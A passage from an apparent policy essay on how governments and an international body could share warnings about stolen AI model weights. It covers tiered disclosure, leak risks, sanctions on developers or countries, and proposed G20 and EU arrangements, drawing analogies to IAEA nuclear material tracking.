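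Most of the incidents are also fairly harmless. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them, or nearly 8 per cent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. In 2024, three out of 147 were, according to the IAEA (2025). Many of the rest involved items such as medical or industrial sources that ended up in scrap metal. An international notice about weights should have a narrower trigger than the domestic report. It could be limited to cases where a usable copy may have left the developer's control and the model is more dangerous than any that is free to download.

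The database is better at revealing patterns. Almost 55 per cent of the thefts happened during authorised transport, and nearly 70 per cent of those in the past decade did. A country with one or two thefts could not have discovered this alone. Weights might also be most exposed while a developer is moving them, for example to a second data centre or an outside tester. But there may be so few thefts of weights that any pattern takes years to appear.

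Governments also use the database to identify seized material from its markings. A shared register of model fingerprints could likewise let police identify an unfamiliar model they find on a criminal's server.

### When a recipient may be the thief

If the developer's full report goes to every member state of an international licensing body, and one of them carried out the theft, that state learns that the developer has noticed, which account the developer has closed and which weaknesses remain unrepaired. Other members' intelligence services learn how to steal the next model.

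Even if every member is innocent, the report may leak. If each of the 40 members has a 3 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70 per cent. With four recipients, the chance is about 11 per cent. The details of the break-in mainly help the handful of governments that have frontier developers to warn. Sending the details to the other members adds most of the risk and very little protection.

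Several arrangements could limit what a thief learns:

| Arrangement | How it works | What the thief could still learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered disclosure | All members learn what the model can do; selected members also learn how the thief got in | That the developer has noticed | The home government may leave out a country merely because it is a rival |
| Small cleared secretariat | A few vetted specialists hold the full report and write a separate warning for each member | Little, unless it recruits one of them | An office full of such reports is worth breaking into |
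| Delayed detail | The method of attack follows once the developer has fixed the weakness | How the attack worked, after it has stopped working there | Other developers stay exposed in the meantime |
| Reporting through the home government | The developer reports only to its own licensing body, which decides what to send abroad | Whatever the government sends | The government may send nothing |

The trafficking database already uses tiered disclosure. The first part of its form records the date, place, type of incident and material, and whether the material has been recovered. The second part describes what happened, and the reporting state can restrict who sees it. International organisations never receive the second part. The IAEA also tells states to appoint contact points who have clearance to handle classified information.

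These arrangements would work better together. The developer would report only to its home licensing body, so sensitive evidence would not pass through several foreign offices. The home government would then have to send the secretariat a short notice, for all members, describing the model's abilities and hardware needs. The government could choose which members received the method of attack before the repairs were finished, but it would have to explain to the secretariat why it left any out. Those members would receive the method after the repairs.

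Even the short notice alerts the thief that the theft has been discovered, so it could be delayed until the intruder has lost access, but for no more than 14 days. In the running example, the forensic firm lowers its estimated probability of continued access to 4 per cent on about day 13, so the notice would go out just before the limit. Trusted allies could be told earlier. So could the country hosting the rented server, unless it is the main suspect, since asking for its help would then only warn it.

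### Suspending a developer or a country

An international body would also need a way to respond to a government that ignored these duties. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organisation that would certify countries whose rules and enforcement met international standards, and leave each government to regulate companies. Member states could then ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialised AI chips.

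The principles in the physical protection convention would make a reasonable checklist for certifying how a country protects weights. They include licences, inspections, effective sanctions and a regulator independent of anyone promoting the industry, and they place the main responsibility for security on the licence holder. The organisation could add that the government must pass on warnings of theft.

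The organisation could instead suspend its approval of a single developer. This is fairer to the country's other developers, but the organisation would have to judge one company's security using evidence that the home government might refuse to supply. It also couldn't stop training inside a country that disagreed, so it would have to rely mostly on other members to enforce the suspension. If the developer kept copies of its weights in data centres abroad, the host governments could order it to take them offline until it had repaired its defences.

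Suspending a whole country makes sense when its regulator is at fault. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating because Mexican oversight of airlines fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Similarly, if a country's AI licensing body were poor, other members could let its existing AI services continue but refuse to host new training runs by its developers.

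A country should never lose its standing over a theft that its government reported. Suppose reporting a theft would lose a country its certification, which would cost it $2 billion in trade, and other countries have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a theft that it hides. By the same calculation as for developers, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = $18 billion, which no international body could impose. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company's incident report is, in the European Commission's words, "not an admission of wrongdoing", and a treaty should have the same rule for governments.

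Even a mild sanction might be impossible to use against the United States. Its companies make the strongest public models and design most of the chips, so cutting it off could hurt the other members more than it hurts the United States. The threat of a cutoff is more credible against a medium-sized country that imports both.

### A member that steals

Espionage is hard to prohibit by treaty, because most governments that could sign also practise it. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents made a narrower agreement that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. A similar promise about weights would at least distinguish a spy agency studying a stolen model from one that passes the model to a local developer.

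The international body would struggle to prove that a member had broken such a promise, but could more easily show that a member had refused an inspection. If a developer's model looked suspiciously like a stolen one, the body could ask that developer's government to have a neutral laboratory compare the two. A government that refused would lose its standing, and nobody would need to establish who had stolen the weights. Similarly, under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's board can report a state to the United Nations if inspectors cannot verify that it has not diverted nuclear material.

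Victims might abuse this power by demanding comparisons with every successful rival. The body could require some evidence first, such as a match on a test that uses only the model's answers, and limit each developer to a few requests a year.

Tiered disclosure would also let the home government withhold the detailed report from a state it suspects of the theft without publicly accusing that state. The suspected state should have no part in deciding the case, and its nationals in the secretariat should not work on the case.

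None of this would catch an intelligence service that kept the stolen model to itself, because governments would almost certainly exclude their military and intelligence systems from inspection, as they did for nuclear material. In that case, the other members could only strengthen their defences.

### Article 78 and the Manchester Compact

The EU can already share some of the AI Office's incident reports abroad. According to Arnold and Llerena, Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states pass information to countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. The provision doesn't require them to do so, and it helps only if the AI Office learns of the theft, which the Code of Practice leaves uncertain.

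Warnings might be harder to send in the other direction. Arnold and Llerena note that some American state laws restrict the sharing of information about companies' internal use of AI. They argue that the United States and its close allies should share selected reports of security incidents, and they think the cost of setting this up is small compared with the benefit. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter also urged the AI Office to work much more actively with other jurisdictions, while protecting trade secrets.

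In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, and it hopes to agree a wider pact on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI that serves the public good. Under the second, developers would be "quick to report incidents" so that governments and the public know about the risks. The statement gives no deadline, does not mention stolen weights and leaves open whether one government would have to warn another.

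The international agreement's prospects are uncertain. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting the agreement ahead of its own AI law. A failure at the G20 could therefore delay both.

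A separate British bill would require companies to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and would cover data centres. Britain might therefore learn of a theft from a data centre on its territory before it had any agreement on whom else to tell.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. These could include a short notice of theft and a contact point in each country, staffed at all hours. Neither would require rivals to trust each other with technical details, which allies could exchange under separate agreements. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, but China is unlikely to send reports of its developers' weaknesses to a British government office. A body with rival states as members would therefore need its own staff and premises rather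 than using the institute as its secretariat.
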